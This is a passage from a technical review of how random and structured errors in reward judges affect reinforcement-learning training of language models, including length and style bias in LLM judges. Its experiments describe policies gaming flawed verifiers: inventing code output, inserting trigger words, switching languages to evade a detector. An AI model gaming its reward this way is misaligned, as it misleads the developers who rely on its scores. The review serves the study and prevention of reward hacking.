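Flips shared by a whole group lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and flips of individual responses or results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Many of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but individual flips lowered performance more in both models.

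Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for every response to a question because they expected that flipping single responses would only slow convergence and have little effect on the final score. The code results suggest that flipping whole questions is the gentler test. It is also less realistic for judges, since a judge that gets one response wrong will seldom also get every other response in the group wrong.

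With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at 20% noise, 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40% and 0.355 at 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so no mistake could repeatedly favor the same response pattern. They varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately in another 25 runs, but these can't establish which error does more harm, because swapping the two rates in that design leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged.

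Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with AI judges that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 0.871. With one of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. That peak is well below the 0.817 the same policy reached with rewards reversed in 40% of groups. The small judge recognized over 90% of correct results, so missed successes cannot be the main problem. They did only one training run per judge and do not claim to have isolated the cause, but random errors would not produce a widening gap between judge reward and true performance.

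Lv and colleagues also found less tolerance for errors when they used learned reward models on open-ended questions. A policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75%-accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and one trained with a 65%-accurate model by a net 25%. The least accurate model's scores were also closer together, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

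### When a delay becomes a loss

Whether random errors do permanent damage depends partly on the starting model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the experiments by Lv and colleagues when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped. The judge's $J$ was then 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weaker reasoning ability, and Llama also did worse than Qwen without noise. PPO may have contributed, because if a model gets all four answers to a question wrong and the rewards flip, PPO can give all four positive advantages, whereas GRPO would give them advantages of zero. In the code experiments with GRPO, flipping the rewards for whole groups of answers left the same Llama model's peak scores within about two points of its peak without noise. However, there was only one run at each noise level, and the scores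 later fell sharply with or without noise.

When the training budget is fixed, noise that only slows learning can also lower the final score, because training stops before the noisy run has caught up. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, the policy trained with a judge whose $J$ was 0.7 finished 2.2 points short. Longer training might have closed that gap, or the gap might have been permanent.

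A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, however long training lasts. The rewards push the share of bad responses down less strongly when $J$ is lower, but the penalty pulls the policy back toward its starting point just as strongly, and training settles where the two balance. Suppose half of the starting model's responses are bad, and the penalty is strong enough that training with a perfect judge settles at 10% bad. Under the equation Rad and colleagues give for this case, training would settle at about 22% bad if the judge's error rates were both 25%, and at about 34% if both were 40%. Lowering the penalty would recover some of the loss but also weaken the protection against drifting too far from the starting model.

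Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, who were testing a way to correct updates for known error rates. The experiments combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of passes. Randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Noise did not cause the whole drop, because the set-up left out the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test. Rad, Lv, Plesner and their colleagues all trained without a KL penalty, so their findings that training tolerates noise don't carry over to set-ups that use one.

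### The dispute over random rewards

A reward with no signal can still raise a model's accuracy, although it should teach nothing if random errors only scale the signal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points. The same methods mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, whose scores stayed flat or fell.

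Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it could not run. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so the increased use of code explains less than half of the gain from random rewards.

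A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping as the way coin-toss rewards can strengthen a habit. Clipping is GRPO's limit on how much a change in a word's probability counts in one update. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.1 stops gaining once it reaches 0.12, while a word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on rare words, so common habits tend to grow. Plesner and colleagues also show algebraically that coin-toss rewards can leave a nonzero average update once probabilities move past the limits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its word choices are, rather than using information in the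 rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on MATH-500 problems, so almost any further training could bring out memorized answers. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement; random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards led to rapid collapse. Shao and colleagues had found a similar contrast on the 2025 AIME, a competition written after the models' training data ended. There, weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that some papers, including Shao and colleagues', underestimated their starting models' accuracy, which makes the later gains look larger.

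Contamination can't be the only explanation, however. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains from random rewards for both Qwen and Llama on tasks that suited each model's existing abilities, and concludes that this fit predicts tolerance of noise better than contamination alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with strings of random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model on them with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem. The reward carried no information in either case, so the useful behaviour had to come from the model and the prompt.

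Each of these explanations may account for part of the effect, and all of them affect how to interpret a noise test. If a model improves with random rewards, its improvement with 40% noise doesn't show that it learned from the correct verdicts. Each test therefore needs a control in which the reward carries no information, a model from another family, and problems that are certain to be new. The errors should also be random, unlike wrong answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that accuracy falls further as the share of these wrong keys grows.

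Lv and colleagues included such a control by flipping 50% of the rewards, which leaves no information in them, and training collapsed. The verdicts in their 40% run must therefore have helped. But they also tried a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "First I need to". That run peaked at 70.21% before it declined, less than two points below the run with 40% noise. Most of the rise from 5% evidently required no checking of answers, so the test could show little of the harm from wrong verdicts. On the Python problems used by Rad and colleagues, where uninformative rewards added only 0.6 points, random errors with a $J$ of 0.3 removed more than half of the gain from training.

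## Training on rewards whose errors depend on the response

Good responses still score higher than bad ones on average when a judge's errors are random, so the policy still learns the task. If the errors depend on a feature such as length, the policy also earns reward for that feature. Training can then make the feature more common even if it doesn't improve quality, and the judge's overall error rates change as the feature spreads.

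### A reward for the feature itself

Let $c$ be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $z$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The judge has a false-positive rate of $f_0$ and a Youden index of $J_0$ on short answers, and $f_1$ and $J_1$ on long ones. Within each length, the average judge reward is the false-positive rate plus $J$ times the true reward, as before. A single equation covers both lengths:

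$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c,z]=f_0+J_0\,c+(f_1-f_0)\,z+(J_1-J_0)\,z\,c.$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes $f_0$. The term $J_0c$ is the true signal, scaled down as it is with random errors. The last two terms are zero if the judge's error rates are the same for both lengths. Otherwise, wrong answers receive a length bonus of $(f_1-f_0)z$, and the final term adjusts that bonus for right answers.

The length-biased judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of right answers, 10% of wrong short ones and 40% of wrong long ones, which gives

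$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid c,z]=0.10+0.80\,c+0.30\,z-0.30\,z\,c.$$

A right answer receives an average reward of 0.9 whether it is long or short, but a wrong one averages 0.4 if it is long and 0.1 if it is short. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, four of them short and four long. The group's mean reward is 0.25 on average, so long answers average 0.15 above it and short ones 0.15 below, and the policy learns to write longer wrong answers.

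Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove this bonus. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a single update sums contributions from many prompts, often hundreds. Random errors push in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of prompts, while the true signal grows in proportion to that number. Errors that follow a shared rule grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch doesn't make them smaller relative to it.

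Wilson and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same maths answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with different rewards and comparing the directions of the resulting updates. On their scale, 1 means the same direction as the update from correct rewards, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative number means a partly opposite one. Flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random gave 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). Flipping the same share by rule, so that the longest right answers failed and the shortest wrong ones passed, gave 0.29. Flipping 31% by this rule gave −0.13. They took these measurements before any training and did not train a policy on the flipped rewards.

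### Where the policy settles

A KL penalty limits how far the bonus can shift the policy. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short general proof.

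With two lengths, the derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose the policy starts with half short and half long answers, and training can change only the share of long ones, $q$. If long and short answers earn $r_L$ and $r_S$ on average, training maximizes

$$q\,r_L+(1-q)\,r_S-\beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{0.5}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.5}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

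$$r_L-r_S=\beta\ln\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{q}{1-q}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r_L-r_S}{\beta}\right).$$

The odds therefore change exponentially with the gap in reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same relation for errors that human raters' moods or fatigue introduce into a reward model. The table applies this relation, with $\beta=0.05$, to the earlier example, in which 50% of short answers and 45% of long ones are right.

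| | True reward | Uniform judge | Length-biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, short answers | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Average reward, long answers | 0.45 | 0.5425 | 0.625 |
| Long minus short | −0.05 | −0.0325 | +0.125 |
| Divided by 0.05 | −1 | −0.65 | +2.5 |
| Odds of long to short | 0.37 | 0.52 | 12.2 |
| Share of long answers | 27% | 34% | 92% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 48.7% | 48.3% | 45.4% |

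Before training, the policy gets 47.5% of its answers right. Training with the uniform judge improves this slightly less than training with the true reward. Developers could recover the difference by multiplying $\beta$ by the judge's $J$ of 0.65, which brings the share of long answers back to 27%. No positive $\beta$ gives that result with the length-biased judge, and lowering the penalty only brings the policy closer to writing nothing but long answers. A KL penalty therefore adds to the shortfall when errors are random but limits the damage when the judge is biased toward length.

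Accuracy falls only slightly in this example because long answers are only slightly worse. The example assumes that training can change an answer's length but not the chance that an answer of a given length is right, which is a fair approximation for problems beyond the policy's ability. If the policy could learn to give right answers as easily as long ones, it would mostly learn to give right answers, because even this judge gives 0.9 for a right answer and 0.4 for a wrong long one. The calculation uses the judge's raw rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.5 here, so it would roughly double the gaps.

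### A population that responds to the test

During this training, the length-biased judge's average reward rises from 0.56 to 0.62 while the share of correct answers falls. The judge's false-positive rates for short and long answers stay the same, but its overall rate rises because the policy writes more long answers, and the judge accepts wrong answers more often when they are long. Of the first 1,000 answers, 250 are short and wrong and 275 are long and wrong. The judge accepts 25 of the short ones and 110 of the long ones, for an overall rate of 135/525, or 0.26. At the optimum, about 38 are short and wrong and 508 are long and wrong, and the judge accepts about 207 of these 546, for a rate of 0.38.

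Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe how a test's error rates vary with the mix of people who take it. A test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. But the mix changes there because someone uses the test on different people, and a false alarm for one patient doesn't make the next patient more like them. In reinforcement learning, each verdict changes the policy, making responses like those the judge accepted more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies a wider class of cases in which predictions alter what they predict, as when traffic forecasts change drivers' routes.

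Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when wrong responses become a larger share of the responses a verifier accepts. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every right response and some wrong ones. The growth partly reinforces itself, because accepted errors contribute more to the update as their share rises. It also depends on what right and wrong responses have in common. Changes that favour right responses over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over right responses, which speeds up the growth, or they may favour right responses over accepted errors and stop it.

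In their simulations of a simple policy, correctness improved when errors made up 10% of accepted responses at the start. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50%, it declined from the beginning. These equations describe ordinary reward maximization, without group-relative advantages. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors for group-relative training.

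Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so the run shows how fast an error the model has already seen can spread but gives little evidence of how a policy discovers one.

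They also prove that no analysis of the training record can reliably detect the problem, because the prompts, responses, verdicts and updates would be exactly the same if every accepted response were right. Detecting the errors requires outside information about correctness, even if only from a person reading the answers.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared many kinds of verifier error on one task, computing sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, using four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. Some errors were random, and others followed a rule. Some rules made the verifier accept wrong answers that were numerically close to the truth or contained a certain word. Others made it reject right answers based on formatting, such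 as whether they used a common marker that opens a displayed formula.

The table shows the share of 500 new problems that the trained models solved on a single attempt, averaged over 16 attempts.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
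| Rejects right answers without the formula marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 100% off | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. In a delay, the true reward lags behind the level seen in clean training but ends up close to it. In a plateau, the true reward rises but stops well below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

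The near-miss rules produced plateaus. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy wrote. The verifier accepts both right and wrong answers that trigger such a rule, so its $J$ among those answers is zero. Once nearly every answer triggers the rule, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. The same thing happened with "Certainly", which the models put in front of mostly sound reasoning. Qwen's plateau score of 64.3% may reflect only a modest gain in skill, because before training it solved 20.6% of the problems at the sampling setting used in training but 53.3% at a setting that makes word choices less random.

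Rewarding the word "Python" led to collapse because it reinforced a way of answering that almost never works. The models wrote Python code that they couldn't run and then made up its output. On the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

The main patterns held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Some did not hold for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never produced the word "python" during training, so the rule involving that word did not harm it. But most of the near-miss rules made it collapse, perhaps because it could already produce near misses and rewarding them could do little to improve it.

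These rules are harsher than many real biases because they work every time. When the verifier accepted wrong "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the rule, since a wrong answer with the word then earns 0.5 on average, while a right answer still earns 1. A trigger can also be hard for the model to produce. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell in a certain range, training was mostly just delayed, and the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3. The damage was greater when the range was wide or close to the length that clean training produces.

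### Which patterns spread

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between plateau and collapse with a measure they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage of the responses that contain a pattern $t$, calculated from true rewards:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the pattern, and $A^*$ is the group-relative advantage a perfect judge would give. In the earlier group of two good and six bad responses, each good response has an advantage of +1.73 and each bad one has an advantage of −0.58. The conditional advantage is about +0.58 for a phrase that appears in one good response and one bad one, and −0.58 for a phrase that appears only in bad responses.

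To test the measure, they picked about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. For each phrase they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
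| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were less frequent, because they spread along with the right answers that contained them. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage did great damage when they were frequent but very little otherwise. The model trained with the verifier that accepted "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as frequent, and the model trained with the verifier that accepted it learned to solve the problems without the phrase.

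Frequency probably matters because a right answer without the phrase receives the same reward as a wrong answer with it, and training more often reinforces whichever the policy writes more often. If right answers become dominant first, nearly every answer receives a reward of 1, and adding the phrase gives little advantage.

The experiment ran each phrase only once, and some runs stopped early. Even the least frequent phrases appeared in about one answer in twenty, so the results don't show what happens to a pattern that starts at one in ten thousand. Conditional advantage also leaves out how reliably the judge accepts the pattern. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines that reliability with starting frequency in an exposure score.

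Evidence from an actual language-model judge is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, and trained Qwen3-4B on the total. On medical questions, phrases of blessing were about as common in successful answers as in failed ones, and the policy began exploiting that bonus around step 68. Self-praise was more common in failed answers, and the policy began exploiting its bonus only around step 460.

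But the policy doesn't learn to exploit every structured error. The weak unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* kept rewarding mistakes that the policy was already making, but didn't make wrong programs more common. This made the training reward 8.4 points higher than with repaired tests. False positives made up 8.8% of the rewarded programs, and nearly half of those were definitely wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

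### Error rates can point the wrong way

A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues took the rule that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer and changed it to accept only those above it or only those below it. The one-sided verifier initially accepts fewer wrong answers and rejects no more right ones, so it has a higher $J$, but training with it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it taught the models to aim too high or too low. With the two-sided rule, the true answer is in the middle of the range that earns a reward.

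Conversely, a very high error rate can do little lasting harm. In another test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Nearly all the right answers were in English at first, so the false-negative rate started close to 1. It dropped quickly as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than they would have with a clean verifier. A policy can learn to avoid false negatives like these because some right answers still earn a reward. But if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the policy can't learn that subject.

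Avoidable false negatives can still do harm. The table of results shows that OLMo finished almost 9 points short when the verifier rejected correct answers that lacked the formula marker. The outcome is even harder to predict when two rules act together. In one experiment, the verifier rejected responses in English and accepted responses containing "Certainly", with rejection taking priority when both rules applied. Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", but OLMo collapsed.

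### Alternating with a trusted verifier

Developers can use an error-free verifier for some training steps if it is too expensive to use for all of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this with three of their faulty verifiers. In the two cases that had led to a plateau, using the error-free verifier once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. In the "python" case, the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required the error-free verifier every second step, so the faulty verifier saved at most half the cost of perfect grading.

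In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Because the faulty verifier then accepted everything, the policy learned only from the steps with error-free rewards. This works well enough when the trigger is a word like "Certainly". But a policy could finish training with good scores and still produce the trigger, which would cause trouble if developers later went back to the faulty verifier alone.

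Moya and colleagues instead use trusted verdicts to check a sample of accepted responses. They then add a correction to each update, which makes the errors they find less likely without slowing the growth in overall acceptance. In their digit task, checking every accepted response raised correctness on test prompts to 97.2%, and checking a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The verifier in that task had one simple flaw that random checks would quickly find, so a quarter may be too few for a judge with many rare flaws.

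### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some wrong rewards do no harm and others speed up learning. Their theory covers a simplified policy that answers a single prompt by choosing from a fixed list of responses. In the simplest case, each response has a score that determines its probability, and training raises the score at a rate of

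$$\text{probability of the response}\times(\text{its reward}-\text{average reward}).$$

Training can therefore raise the score of a common response faster than that of a better but rarer one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's score rises at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372 and the best one's at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144, about 26 times more slowly. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time, and then it hardly changes, because it rarely produces other responses to compare that one with.

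Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. A judge that wrongly gave the mediocre response a very low reward would prevent the delay. By the same reasoning, a middling reward for a common bad response can delay training even if the best response has a higher reward.

They describe two kinds of harmless error. If a wrong reward is below the policy's average at the start, the response generally won't become more likely, so it makes little difference exactly how low the reward is. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect. This second result fits the finding on rare phrases, but the maximum starting probability for which it holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training. It therefore can't guarantee that a rare flaw in a judge will stay harmless over a long run.

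A test on language models supports the point about mediocre responses. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following either one could lead the policy to follow only the easier one. Rewarding only full success let it learn both. The near-miss verifiers used by Egashira and colleagues are a more extreme case because they give nearly right answers the full reward. But a policy can't learn from all-or-nothing rewards if it never fully succeeds. In some of the experiments by Shang and colleagues, the policy failed with these rewards but learned both instructions quickly from partial ones.

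The theory is harder to use for choosing a judge or reward model in advance. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the source of true rewards. They then adjusted the usual accuracy score to ignore ranking errors in which the worse responses scored below the policy's average. The adjusted score usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

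## Length and style bias in judges

The length-biased judge in the earlier examples is invented. Many real judges also give higher scores to long answers, or to answers with headings, lists and bold text, but that alone doesn't prove a bias. A longer answer may include a step or a warning that a shorter one leaves out, and an error-free grader would score it higher too.

### Separating length from quality

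A judge has a length bias if it treats long and short answers of equal quality differently. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, its error rates differ between long and short answers. If it gives grades, researchers can compare its scores for long and short answers that deserve the same grade.

A raw correlation between length and score can mislead in either direction. If every extra 100 words adds half a point of true quality, a perfect judge's scores will rise by half a point per 100 words. If every extra 100 words is filler that lowers true quality by half a point, and a biased judge adds half a point for the length, its scores won't change with length.

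*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness with two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer contains added filler, and in the other, the shorter answer is missing real content. The Llama and Gemini judges favoured length in general. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o tended to penalize filler but still rewarded completeness. A single figure for how often a judge picks the longer answer would mix its reaction to filler with its reaction to completeness.

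Controlled rewriting is the most common way to hold quality fixed. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with pairs of responses for which people had recorded a preference. One model rewrote the preferred response to remove a feature, such as decorative formatting, and rewrote the other response to add it. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the new versions, and the study kept only the pairs on which it still agreed with the original human preference. Of 500 pairs for each feature, 291 remained for length and 304 for formatting. This filter may make judges look better than they are, because if Gemini 2.5 Pro shares one of their biases, it will reject the pairs on which that bias is strongest.

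Regression works with answers as they are. In the simplest version,

$$\text{score}=a+b\,q+c\,z,$$

$q$ is a trusted grade, $z$ is the answer's length, and $c$ measures the length bias. If $q is left out, $c$ reflects the raw correlation between scores and length, and if $q$ is imprecise, $c$ still includes part of that correlation. Suppose a perfect judge, which has no length bias, grades answers whose quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, and a fifth of the variation in the trusted grades is noise. The regression will still show scores rising by an eighth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of length.

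When people and the judge grade the same answers, a regression can also estimate how much more the judge rewards length than people do:

$$\text{score}=a+b\,g+c\,z+d\,g\,z.$$

Here $g$ is 1 for the judge's scores and 0 for people's, $c$ is the reward people give for length, and $d$ is the extra reward the judge gives for it. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) develops a statistical model for such gaps, with confidence intervals, and applies it to six judges. A few human labels were enough to bring the judges' scores closer to people's.

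The most direct design uses only labels from a trusted grader, who marks a sample of the policy's own answers. The researchers then calculate the judge's error rates separately for long and short answers. This requires no rewriting of answers and no assumption about how scores depend on length, but it takes many labels. If the judge accepts about 25% of wrong answers, estimating that rate to within 5 points takes about 290 wrong long answers and as many wrong short ones. The difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

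### Judges of 2025 and 2026

The table shows some of Zhou and colleagues' results. Each figure is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

| Judge | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
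| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 12.5% | 22.2% |

The 2025 judges are much less sensitive to length than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but length still affects all of them. Their accuracy on the original pairs is a poor predictor of this sensitivity. o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both 84% accurate overall, but o4-mini was almost three times as sensitive to length.

These figures overstate the net effect because they leave out verdicts that went from wrong to right. Across all twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, and its accuracy fell by almost 22 points.

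The test also can't reveal a bias against long answers, because it always lengthens the worse response. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested both directions, using 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one answer with redundant phrases, and the judges were instructed to ignore length. For 150 of the questions, the study also used versions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of verdicts favouring the altered answer.

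| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Better answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 | −16 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | +2 | −4 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 | −68 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five 2026 judges penalized it. When an invented citation was added to the better answer, that answer gained 6 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but lost 32 to 39 points with the 2026 judges.

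Emotional tone had by far the largest effect, but some of that effect may be justified, because a rewrite like the angry one that asks the reader, "Do I have to spell it out for you?" may also make an answer less clear. The effect depends heavily on the particular text, since some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none.

Not every judge shows this reversal on padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger judges have less verbosity bias but still have some. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that also read images, found them more vulnerable to verbosity than to answer order. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. One, Clef Flash, still favoured padded answers by 5 to 6 points. Developers therefore can't infer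 the direction of a judge's length bias from its age.

### Apparent bias from a limited scale

Padding an answer made Claude Sonnet 5.5 choose it 12 percentage points less often when it was the better answer, but only 1 point less often when it was the worse one. The smaller drop doesn't show that the judge tolerates padding in weak answers, because it chose the worse answer only about 3% of the time without padding, so that share could fall by at most 3 points.

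The limits of the grading scale can also create an apparent bias or hide a real one. Suppose a lenient judge adds 2 points to every answer on a scale that ends at 10. A trusted grader would give the short answers a 9 and the long ones a 6, but the judge gives them 10 and 8 because it can't give an 11. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2, and this would appear in the regression on $g$ and $z$ as a one-point bonus for length, even though the judge would give a long and a short answer of the same quality the same score.

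The compression still matters for training because it removes a third of the short answers' lead before any division by the standard deviation. The remedy is a stricter judge or a scale with more room at the top, rather than a length penalty, which would add a second error.

Economists have a similar problem when they estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes between groups. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the difference between two ordinal ratings is not well defined, which undermines the usual method. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review alternatives, including logit models, for outcomes with a limited range.

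*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, compares chatbots' replies in test and control conversations. Two AI judges scored the same replies. The first gave the control replies an average of 0.289, while the second almost never used the lowest score, zero, and averaged 1.207. The estimated effect was negative in 1 of 24 comparisons with the first judge and in 8 of 24 with the second, although the two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically. The likely cause was a clause in the rubric that the second judge applied too broadly. A comparison of padded and plain answers could go wrong in the same way.

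Auditors can check for a ceiling effect by repeating the analysis without the scores near the limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this when testing how earlier scores influence a judge that grades out of 5. Scores that started near the top fell more, which suggested a ceiling effect. But scores away from the ceiling still fell by an average of 0.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.34), so the ceiling could not explain the whole result.

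Repeating the audit on another scale is also useful. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing only a scale's format, range or sign moved about 20% of texts into a different category, and that detailed rubrics didn't reduce this sensitivity.

A third option is to stop treating grades as equally spaced. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model from educational testing in which the probability of grade $k$ is

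$$P(X=k)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{m=1}^{k}(\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_m)\right).$$

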